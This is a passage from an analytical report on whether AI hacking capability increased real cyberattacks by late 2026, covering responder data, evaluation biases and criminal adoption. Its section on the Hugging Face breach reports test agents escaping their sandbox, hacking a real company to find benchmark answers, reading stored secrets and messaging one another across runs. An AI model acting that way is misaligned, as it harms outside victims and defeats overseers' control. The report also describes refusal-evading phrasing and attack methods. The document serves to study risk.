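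Reuters did not draw a random sample of the industry, and firms that sell protection have a commercial reason to stress danger. These are reasons to be cautious about the vaguer statements but not to dismiss the survey, since Sophos and Huntress have the same incentive and reported no increase. The type of service also doesn't neatly separate the firms that saw a rise from those that didn't. All four of Sophos, Huntress, Arctic Wolf and eSentire monitor customers' systems continuously, but the figures from Arctic Wolf and eSentire rose by about two-thirds.

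Knowing the size of each firm's caseload would help more. If a firm with 50 cases saw a 60% rise and a firm with 1,000 cases saw none, their combined caseload would grow by less than 3%. Reuters reported percentages for most firms but no caseloads, so nobody can calculate an industry total from its survey.

Counting incidents also treats easy and difficult cases alike. Among Rapid7's cases, minor intrusions rose sharply while severe ones stayed level. For example, if 20 of every 100 incidents had been severe a year earlier, 20 of every 141 would be severe now, and the rest would have increased by about half. Sophos, by contrast, handled the same number of incidents but recorded 23% more billable hours. Its cases may have become more complex, but the firm may also have done more work on each one for other reasons.

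### Comparing the series by date, population and severity

Two other sources cover part of the period between the 2025 surveys and October 2026. NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) describes July to September as the busiest quarter in two years for New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. Reported incidents rose from 1,129 in the previous quarter to 1,694, according to News Wire's *NZ cyber incidents hit two-year high as losses double, NCSC* (2026).

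The security company Check Point publishes a monthly count of attacks on organisations. Its worldwide average for August 2026 was 2,422 attacks per organisation per week, 22% more than a year before (Gibson, 2026, *August cyberthreats surge as ransomware nearly doubles*). The count mainly measures attempts, since no organisation suffers thousands of successful break-ins a week.

| Source | Period | Who or what it covers | Change |
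|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Cases that contributors share | Record number of cases, but no reliable trend |
| DSIT and the Home Office | Year before interviews in August to December 2025 | UK businesses | 43% affected, unchanged |
| Gibson | August 2026 | Attacks that Check Point counts | Up 22% on the year |
| Edelman | June to September 2026 | US adults | No detectable rise |
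| News Wire | July to September 2026 | Incidents reported in New Zealand | Up 50% on the quarter |
| Claims Journal | October 2026 | Responders' clients | Median rise of 41% on the year at seven firms |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. The British survey and Verizon's data end before the strongest hacking models of 2026 existed, so they can't show whether those models increased attacks. The responders' figures cover October, after Epoch AI's September poll on cyber incidents. A flat series up to September and a sharp rise in October can both be accurate. The later section on adoption discusses why the change came then.

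The New Zealand figures and the US polls overlap, but the events they measure differ greatly in frequency. New Zealand has about 5.3 million people, so its reported incidents rose from roughly two to roughly three per 10,000 people in a quarter. A poll of 2,000 adults could not detect a change that small. Even if reported incidents at American companies had risen by the same proportion, the Epoch AI polls could still have been flat.

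New Zealand's rise is also less remarkable over a longer period, because the centre received at least about as many reports in the third quarter of 2024, when AI models were much worse at hacking. Ordinary changes in crime, or in how willing people are to report it, can evidently produce a quarter like this one. The responders' increases are harder to dismiss because so many firms reported them in the same month, including several that compared their incident counts with the previous year's.

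The evidence on severity is the least settled. Rapid7's severe cases were level in October, but the New Zealand incidents that needed the centre's specialist team rose from 92 to 179 in the third quarter. That rise is too large to be chance if the incidents were independent, though a single widely exploited flaw could have caused many of them. The two organisations also use different standards, since New Zealand's centre assigns its specialists to cases of potential national significance, while Rapid7 applies its own definition of a severe incident to its clients.

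Reported losses in New Zealand rose from NZ$2.7 million to NZ$5.9 million, and the average per reported incident rose from about NZ$2,400 to NZ$3,500. A few expensive cases could account for this. Insurance claims may eventually provide a broader measure of damage, but they take time to appear. In its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), the cyber insurer Resilience expected losses to lag behind the arrival of agentic attacks.

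Even if the rise in the totals were confirmed, AI's share of it would still be uncertain. By the formula above, AI could produce a 41% increase by doubling the success rate of 41% of attempts, or by tripling that of about 20%. A 41% increase in attempts at the same success rate would have the same effect. Check Point's figures suggest that attempts were already rising in August. If the 22% rise it reported applied to the responders' clients, the share of attempts that succeed or the share of breaches that are discovered would have to increase by only about 16% to account for the rest. The two figures come from different organisations and months, so this calculation only illustrates how much of the increase a rise in attempts could explain and doesn't estimate AI's contribution.

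## Whether the tests overstate real attacking ability

If AI models are much worse at attacking real organisations than at passing tests, that could explain why test scores are high while breach totals change slowly. However, some test conditions make scores too low, and the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues acknowledges errors in both directions.

### Conditions that make a test easier than a real attack

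The most obvious omission from AISI's ranges is a security team, so the scores are probably too high. Researchers have begun to measure the difference by having a second AI model defend the network. Mayoral-Vilches et al. (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, report that an AI attacker took over every machine in an undefended network but had a success rate of only 0–55% against an AI defender. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up from the same group, describe the earlier result as a reduction *by* 0–55%. That is a much weaker claim, because it means the defender may have made no difference in some cases. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that supplies AI security models.

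The follow-up also shows how hard it is to separate the defender's effect from the network's. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two ranges, a company network and a military network, ten times each. The AI defender had a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten firewalls, then tried to detect and contain the intrusion. Opus 4.6 compromised the company network in all ten sessions, and in eight it took over the defender's management software. On the military network, the defender won or held the attacker to a stalemate every time.

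But in the group's earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military range, compared with 4 hours for a company range. The new sessions lasted about six hours, so Opus 4.6 might have failed on the military range even with nobody defending it. Balassone and colleagues think more time would not have helped, because the attackers had started repeating the same scans.

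AISI also doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, which again makes scores too high. In a long attack, even a small risk at each step adds up. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack. A model that could perform every step would finish only 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 1% risk per step, it would finish 72% of the time. The real risk varies from one network to another. The nearest evidence is Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model scored 100% on network attack but only 52% on evasion.

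Most ranges contain a route to the objective because the designers put one there. A real network may have no weakness that the attacker can reach, so this too biases scores upwards. Zero Energy removed this advantage, and both Astra models still succeeded in every completed run. Another Irregular test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 14%, 15%, 17% and none. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. But all of GPT-6 Astra's scores are well below its 100% on ExploitBench, where the tester supplies a known flaw. It can sometimes succeed without being given the flaw. When OpenAI tested it on 20 recent browser flaws, it also discovered and used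 two that were previously unknown.

Starting a model inside the network also raises its score. An attacker's chance of success is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of completing the attack once inside. If a model completes every attack that begins inside a network but can get into only 5% of targets, its overall success rate is 5%. All three of AISI's ranges in effect began after the break-in, so they provide little evidence about a model's chance of getting in. The bias is smaller for criminals who already have a stolen password.

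A test also gives the model a clear goal and an unmistakable sign of success, such as finding a secret string. Outside a test, someone has to work out which of the model's discoveries are real. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with the newest models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but that about 30% of the models' findings were false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that without knowing the false-alarm rate of Mythos Preview's unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's published successes are typical.

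False alarms probably hinder attackers less than they hinder defenders. A defender has to check every report, but an attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works. Lee Klarich, the product chief at Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that attackers already have the expertise to direct these models.

The effect of repeated tries depends on what a failure costs. A test that allows 12 tries assumes that a failure doesn't end the attack. If s is the chance of success on each try and c is the chance that defenders shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is:

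**P = s / (s + c)**

With s at 20% and c at 40%, P is 33% for a single target. But a criminal who doesn't care which company they rob can move on to another, and with five such targets they would have an 87% chance of at least one break-in. Scores that allow many tries therefore overstate the danger to a particular well-watched organisation much more than the danger from opportunistic criminals.

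### Conditions that make scores too low

Testers often give models fewer resources than a determined attacker would. For its time-horizon estimates, for example, AISI limited models to one-fortieth of the tokens it allowed in its early ranges. AISI has pointed out that extra computing power can make the same model notably more capable.

Some tasks may also be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Leaving those out raises GPT-6 Astra's score from 42.4% to about 54%. The other 700 tasks are 78% of the total, more than the 60–70% that the benchmark's creators thought feasible. Models may have reached some of the answers in ways the creators didn't intend.

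How often a model refuses a request depends heavily on the wording. In 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda gave three leading models the same requests worded in two ways. The models complied with 64–81% of the requests when the wording revealed a malicious purpose, and with 90–99% when the requests were phrased as ordinary technical questions. On an older set of openly criminal requests from another benchmark, they complied with only 8–34%. An evaluation that uses openly criminal requests can therefore make a model look much less useful to attackers than it is.

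### Trials on live systems

A trial on a real network avoids some of these problems. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Penetration testing is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They evaluated each agent on its first ten hours of work.

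The researchers' own agent framework, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that hands out work to other agents, and a separate component that checks their findings. Every entrant received a score based on its findings:

**Total score = sum over findings of (technical complexity + severity weight)**

The severity weight ranged from 1 for a purely informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw. Entrants got more credit for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming it existed.

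| Entrant | Share of findings that were valid | Complexity | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 100% | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 82% | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 100% | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 55% | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 57% | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 100% | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 |
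| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 80% | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It would have come third on complexity alone and second on severity alone, so its rank depends little on the scoring system. The cheaper version, which used GPT-5, beat half the professionals and cost about $18 an hour. Three copies could run for less than the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional.

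The choice of software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS but only 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. On the CTF tasks in Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps a model plan and carry out long tasks but doesn't add to its knowledge of hacking, so it helps little on short puzzles. Claude Code and another framework, MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing, although the same underlying models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. A tester with only those two tools could have concluded that the models were no threat to this network.

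Lin and colleagues also measured how much a clear goal helps. They gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each flaw at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was noticing the weakness. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals used one to find a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed. ARTEMIS did better on an older server because it worked without a browser, while the professionals' browsers would not load the page.

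The trial was still easier than a real attack because every entrant received a student-level account, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The network was also not an especially hard target, since all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw. On the other hand, the 2025 models in the trial were much weaker than those of late 2026.

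Experience at XBOW, a company that sells AI penetration testing, helps show what a model loses when it can't interact with its target. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark of open-source web applications with flaws that people had already found. A model passed only if it demonstrated a working exploit within 80 actions. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

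Mythos Preview's performance fell more when it lost access to the running website than when it lost access to the code, even though every flaw in this benchmark was visible in the code. Ziegler adds that many real weaknesses come from how a company configures and combines its software, so they never appear in the application's code. Good results at reading code may therefore overstate what a model can do to a website. XBOW sells the tools that connect models to live sites, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The company also found that a different model with more time could be more accurate than Mythos Preview for less money, so testing one model at one budget may misjudge attackers' abilities.

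### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence about production systems, the ones a company's customers use, came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with safeguards reduced to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI later reported that agents running on the models exploited an unknown flaw in a supporting service and reached the internet on 8 July. They then looked for the test's answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

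Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face by combining login details already exposed on the internet with flaws they found in its systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Meta, like Anthropic, later disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

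Several common objections to hacking tests don't apply to this case. Nobody had planted a route into Hugging Face or given the agents an account there, and the company had working defences. It detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection.

The breach also suggests that the tests' lack of a penalty for noise may matter less than expected, because an alert hinders an attacker only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

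A model can evidently contribute to a break-in at a real company even if it fails every attempt at Zero Energy, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Sol had a smaller role in the Hugging Face break-in than the research model. One of its agents reproduced a technique that had already worked and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the company's controls blocked its attempts to get much further.

However, one breach isn't enough to calculate a success rate. OpenAI mentions other attempts that failed, but nobody has published a count of the targets on which agents could have succeeded. The agents also worked under unusually favourable conditions. Some had token budgets far larger than those in OpenAI's public products, and agents in separate test runs left messages for one another, so a discovery in one run could help the others.

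The case is even weaker evidence about crime, because no criminal had access to the model that carried out most of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company's first description of it as a "pre-release model", but OpenAI later clarified that it had never intended to release it. OpenAI also found that its normal product software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than a factor of 100. That result concerns models that break in without being asked, so it doesn't show how well the same safeguards would stop a person who deliberately uses a model to break in. The breach is evidence that AI can succeed against production systems, but it doesn't show how many attackers use AI.

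### The 2025 critique and later results

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda start from standard risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A hacking test identifies the hazard but covers only part of what determines how often it will occur. How often attackers use a model also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill and doesn't make them easier to detect. The damage depends on who adopts the model and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

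Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, where they infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited scammers. Chatbots could write fluent deceptive emails from late 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. A separate industry count fell suddenly that year, and its compilers attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names.

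Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied their framework to chatbots as assistants for hackers. They wrote 100 questions about specific technical tasks and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered 52%, 55% and 33% correctly. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate. The chatbots made known methods somewhat faster but did not greatly reduce costs or allow complete novices to carry out a whole attack.

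Newer agents have made much of that assessment outdated. In RAND's second study, Claude Code completed whole attack chains with only simple instructions. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also listed developments that would increase their concern, including much more accurate open-weight models without safety training and freely available tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack. They noted that building software for AI agents still took great skill, but attackers can now download one of the open-source frameworks in Miessler's index instead.

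The general argument has held up better than the case study. Even a perfect score on Zero Energy doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked researchers to measure what attackers can do without AI and to compare costs, but few hacking tests do either.

They also considered the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They replied that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. Events since then support the objection, at least for AI agents, because test scores were already climbing before most of the ledger's cases in which AI carried out attack work.

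### How much of the gap overestimation can explain

Overestimation is a good explanation for much of the gap in 2025, when a high CTF score was a poor guide to whether a real attack would succeed. Models were getting better at isolated puzzles, but none completed The Last Ones until Mythos Preview did in spring 2026. Even the well-resourced GTG-1002 group seems to have failed against most of its targets.

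The flat totals up to September 2026 can't alone show whether the tests exaggerate AI's effect or few attackers use it. Suppose the tests imply that AI triples an attacker's chance of success, but on real networks it raises that chance by only half. If 10% of attempts use AI, the total number of successful attacks rises by 5% instead of 20%. The total would rise by a similar amount, 4%, if AI did triple the chance but only 2% of attempts used it.

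Given the Zero Energy results and the Hugging Face breach, exaggerated tests are the less likely of the two explanations. Many organisations are also easier targets than Zero Energy's network or Hugging Face. Verizon's data show that known flaws often go unfixed, and the agents that attacked Swiss organisations generally relied on such flaws or on weak passwords. A weakly defended range is a fairly realistic test of attacks on victims like these.

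It is uncertain how much a fast, competent security team reduces the success of the strongest models. AISI has not tested the Astra models against such a team, and the available trials with active defenders used an older model as the attacker and an AI as the defender. If such teams stop most AI intrusions early, break-ins could become more common without a rise in serious damage. Rapid7's October caseload fits that pattern, but New Zealand's rise in serious incidents in the previous quarter does not.

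## Slow adoption and limits other than hacking skill

Even if the tests are roughly right about what AI models can do, breach totals could stay flat for two reasons. Attackers may be slow to adopt the models, in which case a rise in attacks is only delayed. Or something other than hacking skill, such as the work of collecting a ransom, may limit the number of attacks. Totals would then rise little even after most attackers had adopted AI.

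A new technology usually spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The sociologist Everett Rogers called the first 2.5% of users innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. The table shows what the two explanations predict as AI spreads through these groups. It assumes that AI triples an attacker's chance of success, that adopters make as many attempts as anyone else, and that defences don't change. The last column also assumes that criminals only have enough staff to handle 10% more victims than they have now.

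| Who has adopted AI (invented effects) | Share of attempts using AI | Rise in attacks if adoption is the only limit | Rise if criminals can handle only 10% more victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Early adopters as well | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Early majority as well | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Late majority as well | 84% | 168% | 10% |

At first the predictions are identical, so a flat total can't separate the explanations unless one also knows how far adoption has gone.

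### Adoption on criminal forums

Much of the evidence on adoption comes from online forums where criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) searched a commercial archive of 170 forums for discussions of malicious AI use between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads, and removing irrelevant ones, such as bare lists of free AI tools, left 163 conversations among 1,661 contributors.

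They concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity. A small group of innovators was trying it out, but too few had adopted it for its use to spread to other criminals.

Forum members had practical reasons to hesitate about using AI. Commercial models often refused criminal requests, and experienced users assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic kept records and helped the police. Open-weight models offered more privacy but were weaker, and slow on a home computer. Members mentioned 27 AI products made for criminals, but only six came up more than twice. They dismissed many as scams or as ordinary chatbots with the refusals removed, and some feared that a seller could secretly collect whatever the buyer stole.

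Forum discussions are an imperfect guide to what criminals do. Dupont and colleagues note that some contributors are probably undercover investigators, and that criminals with a valuable method have good reason to keep it secret. The study could therefore understate adoption among the most capable groups, even though it covered some invitation-only forums.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a much larger study that followed the forums for another year. They searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts, found 97,895 threads with AI-related terms from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Coding assistants saved time for people who could already program. Beginners got little from the assistants because they could download ready-made attack scripts that required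 no programming. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. The clearest gains were in businesses that criminals had already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

Hughes and colleagues then extended their data to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude for programming in large numbers, much as the software industry did. The archive gained about 77,000 matching threads in those seven months, against 98,000 in the previous three years. Some of that growth may come from wider data collection or from common search terms such as "model", but it fits the qualitative finding that use was spreading.

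AI-assisted coding had become a normal part of forum members' work, but it did not make them noticeably richer. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This is what one would expect if programming had never been the main limit on their profits. The few discussions of AI agents were mostly about dull administrative tasks and running bots.

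*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, found that adoption also varied by stage of the crime. Early stages, such as acquiring skills and techniques, accounted for 86% of AI-related content. Carrying out the fraud and extracting the money accounted for 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. AI first appeared in discussions of those two stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

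Security companies disagree about the speed of adoption. Group-IB, which monitors criminal forums, calls it "strikingly fast", but by its own count, posts about AI misuse drew 298,231 replies in 2025, slightly fewer than at the 2023 peak. Flat discussion doesn't prove slow adoption, though, because people may talk less about a tool once it is common. On the forum Dread, AI posts drew extra attention only in the sections where AI was still rare.

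In early 2025, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* found only "a handful" of forum users adding AI to their tools. Together with the two academic studies, this suggests that AI use grew gradually from a few experimenters to widespread use for programming by mid-2026, with agents still uncommon. The Cambridge data end the month the ARTEX framework came out, so they can't show whether forum members took up agents afterward.

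One theory is that groups of middling ability gain the most from AI, because beginners can't direct a model or spot its mistakes, while elite state hackers can already do most of what it offers. The Cambridge forum study supports the claim about beginners, but mostly for chatbots and coding assistants. In RAND's second study, agents completed whole attacks after simple instructions, so beginners may catch up as agents spread. The claim about elite hackers is harder to check because they don't discuss their work on open forums.

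### Who could use the strongest models

Attackers can only adopt models they can get, and the most capable hacking models of spring and summer 2026 were available to few people, or only briefly. Weaker models became easier to obtain over the same period. The table lists the main changes in access before September, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began to see more AI-assisted attacks.

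| Month in 2026 | Model or tool | Who could use it | Months before September |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Companies chosen by Anthropic | 5 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, for a short time | 3 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight model) | Anyone able to run or rent it | 2 |
| July | ARTEX (attack framework) | Anyone | 2 |

A US government order cut short Fable 5's first release. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from others, so it switched the models off for everyone. Even without the order, an attacker would have had to get past the model's safeguards and accept that Anthropic could see the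 requests.

Safeguards make AI models harder to misuse, though they don't stop a determined attacker. After late 2024, members of the forums in the Cambridge archive complained that methods for getting around refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. A black market in accounts also developed. One seller quoted by Dupont and colleagues offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. According to the security company ReliaQuest, criminals would rather buy access to someone else's model because a reliable AI hacking tool is expensive and difficult to build.

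People can run open-weight models without any monitoring by the developer, and by 2026 these models were only some months behind the leading closed models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive with Opus on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

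Its successor, Kimi K3, arrived in July, with the weights due by the 27th. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in tests by the British and American governments, it completed AISI's 32-step company range only once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 also failed to run arbitrary code through any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so through about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

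A criminal with Kimi K3 therefore had a model that was mediocre at writing exploits but could sometimes work its way through a weakly defended network. To run it privately, most attackers would have to rent servers or pay a hosting company. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a home computer's graphics card holds. The price can still be very low, since AISI's runs with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost about a dollar.

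### The UK agency's "marked rise"

On 24 November 2026, the UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned of attacks that use agentic frameworks. Security teams designed these programs to test their own defences, and they work much like the scaffolds in hacking tests. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had seen an increase in these attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The framework attracting the most attention was ARTEX, and the agency named five others, including PentAGI.

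Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that the agents tried many of an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others left the intruder with a foothold that a person or another agent could use later.

The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks to the frameworks' wide availability, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. AI helped attackers through speed, persistence and exhaustive searching. For example, an agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years because no human intruder had the patience to look for it. The agency did not find that AI had given attackers new methods. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get.

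On this account, the restrictions on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 matter less than they first seem to. Attackers who rely on familiar weaknesses need a model that can operate standard tools, even if it isn't the best at writing exploits, along with software that keeps it working and a supplier that won't close their account. GTG-1002 had built such a system around Claude Code by September 2025, but it was a well-resourced state group, and Anthropic shut down its accounts. By the following summer, much less capable attackers could download this kind of software and choose from several cheap models.

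The order of events fits an adoption lag, but that is weak support on its own because the length of the lag depends on the starting event. The lag is two months if counted from Kimi K3 and ARTEX, five from Mythos Preview, and a year from the GTG-1002 campaign. A rise at almost any time in 2026 would therefore have looked like a delayed effect of some earlier event.

The link between particular tools and particular attacks is better evidence. CERT-EU identified ARTEX in the October attack on the European Commission, about three months after the framework's release, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Some attackers had evidently adopted the new software quickly. How much they contributed to the overall increase in attacks is much less certain. The increase is described only as "a marked rise", so nobody can subtract the framework attacks from responders'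 October caseloads and see how much of it remains.

A change in the kind of attack may also have affected the number of recorded incidents. The NCSC described the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect. If some criminals switched from quiet manual intrusions to noisy automated ones, victims would discover a larger share of intrusions, and recorded incidents would rise even if the total number of intrusions stayed the same.

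Future data could show whether the September surge reflects a lag in adoption or a coincidence. If rapid adoption began in September, incidents involving frameworks should keep increasing for many months and spread to new groups of attackers. If the surge came mostly from one popular tool or a few badly exposed products, it should fade once defenders learn to block the tool or fix the products.

### Why a new exploit may not lead to more attacks

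After Mythos Preview, many people assumed that AI's rapidly growing ability to find flaws would cause attacks to grow rapidly too. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe tests this assumption against earlier predictions, much as Lukošiūtė and Swanda did with phishing. People had expected large increases in deceptive messages from cheap chatbots, phone scams from realistic AI voices, and misinformation from deepfakes. All three technologies are now almost free and take no special skill to use. Attackers adopted them for some purposes, but Saxe sees far less of each kind of abuse than was predicted.

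Saxe argues that attackers want money, secrets or disruption, and choose the easiest method that works in their circumstances. Most can already get what they want through phishing, stolen passwords or known flaws, so they don't need a model that finds unknown ones. Using a new exploit against a real target also takes more skill and infrastructure than sending more phishing emails, so he expects adoption to be slower than it was for chatbots.

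One reader replied that fraud had grown enormously. The FBI recorded losses of $4.2 billion from internet crime in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025, an average increase of about 38% a year. These figures are a serious challenge to the claim that little has changed, but they don't show that AI caused the growth. The reader described the increase as steady from 2020, and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Attributing the later losses to AI would require evidence that they grew faster than the earlier trend or were concentrated in frauds that use AI.

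As Saxe predicted, attackers have kept using familiar weaknesses since September. But AI-assisted attacks still rose, because agents made the familiar methods cheaper and more thorough. Saxe's case against an explosion of attacks through newly found flaws doesn't rule out an increase in ordinary attacks. Britain's NCSC combines the two ideas in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review. It considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

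An older economic argument helps show when cheaper methods would lead to more attacks. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft asked why most internet users escape harm each year even though many have weak passwords and careless habits. Their answer was that a criminal who attacks people in bulk can't know in advance which targets will pay off. The attack has to be profitable on average:

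**Success rate × gain per success > cost per target**

Many attacks that work in a demonstration never become common because carrying them out on a large scale would cost more than they would bring in. For example, some people use their dog's name as a bank password. A thief who knew the name could rob them, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the thief could steal.

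AI can make unprofitable attacks profitable by lowering their cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack requires $10 of research per target and succeeds against one target in 200, for a gain of $1,000. The expected gain is $5 per target, so the attacker loses $5 on average. If an AI agent does the research for $1, the attacker makes an average profit of $4 per target, and criminals who had ignored the attack could soon take it up. The lack of profit therefore explains why little has changed so far, but it does not guarantee that this will continue.

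The result also depends on how much of the gain the criminal can keep. If only one in ten of the successful attacks in the example yields money the criminal can withdraw, the expected gain falls to 50 cents, and even the $1 attack isn't worthwhile.

### Extortion, cashing out and saved labour

Turning access into money is often harder than getting in. Florêncio and Herley made this point about bank fraud in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012). Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so thieves need money mules, people who receive the stolen funds and pass them on in a form the bank can't recall. If mules are scarce, a thief with 10,000 stolen passwords may earn no more than one with 1,000.

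Ransomware has a similar bottleneck. The gang has to work out what the stolen files are worth, negotiate with the victim, receive the payment and launder it. Its slowest stage determines its output:

**Completed extortions = the smallest of (victims broken into, victims negotiated with, payments laundered)**

A gang that can break into ten companies a month but has staff to negotiate with only four would earn nothing extra from an AI agent that doubled its break-ins to 20. Its income would double if an agent could negotiate with eight victims at once. Hughes and colleagues likewise argue that the difficult part of a criminal business is usually administration, dealing with customers and cashing out, since most of the technical work already relies on ready-made tools.

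Several things weaken this limit. A gang with too many break-ins can sell the surplus to other criminals, since specialists have long traded in access to compromised networks. The limit then depends on the capacity of the whole market rather than one gang, so it is looser. AI could also take over the slow stages. Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied were already discussing agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised, though AI was nearly absent from the money-extracting stages on Dread, which suggests that such uses were still rare. The limit hardly affects spies or saboteurs, who don't need to collect payments. Thieves who steal cryptocurrency directly don't have to negotiate either, although they still have to launder it.

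AI can also save criminals work without producing more victims. If the programmer who maintains a gang's malicious software can do the job in half the time, the gang may pay the programmer less and attack as many companies as before. If more gangs used AI this way, the number of attacks labelled as involving AI would rise, but the total number of attacks would stay the same.

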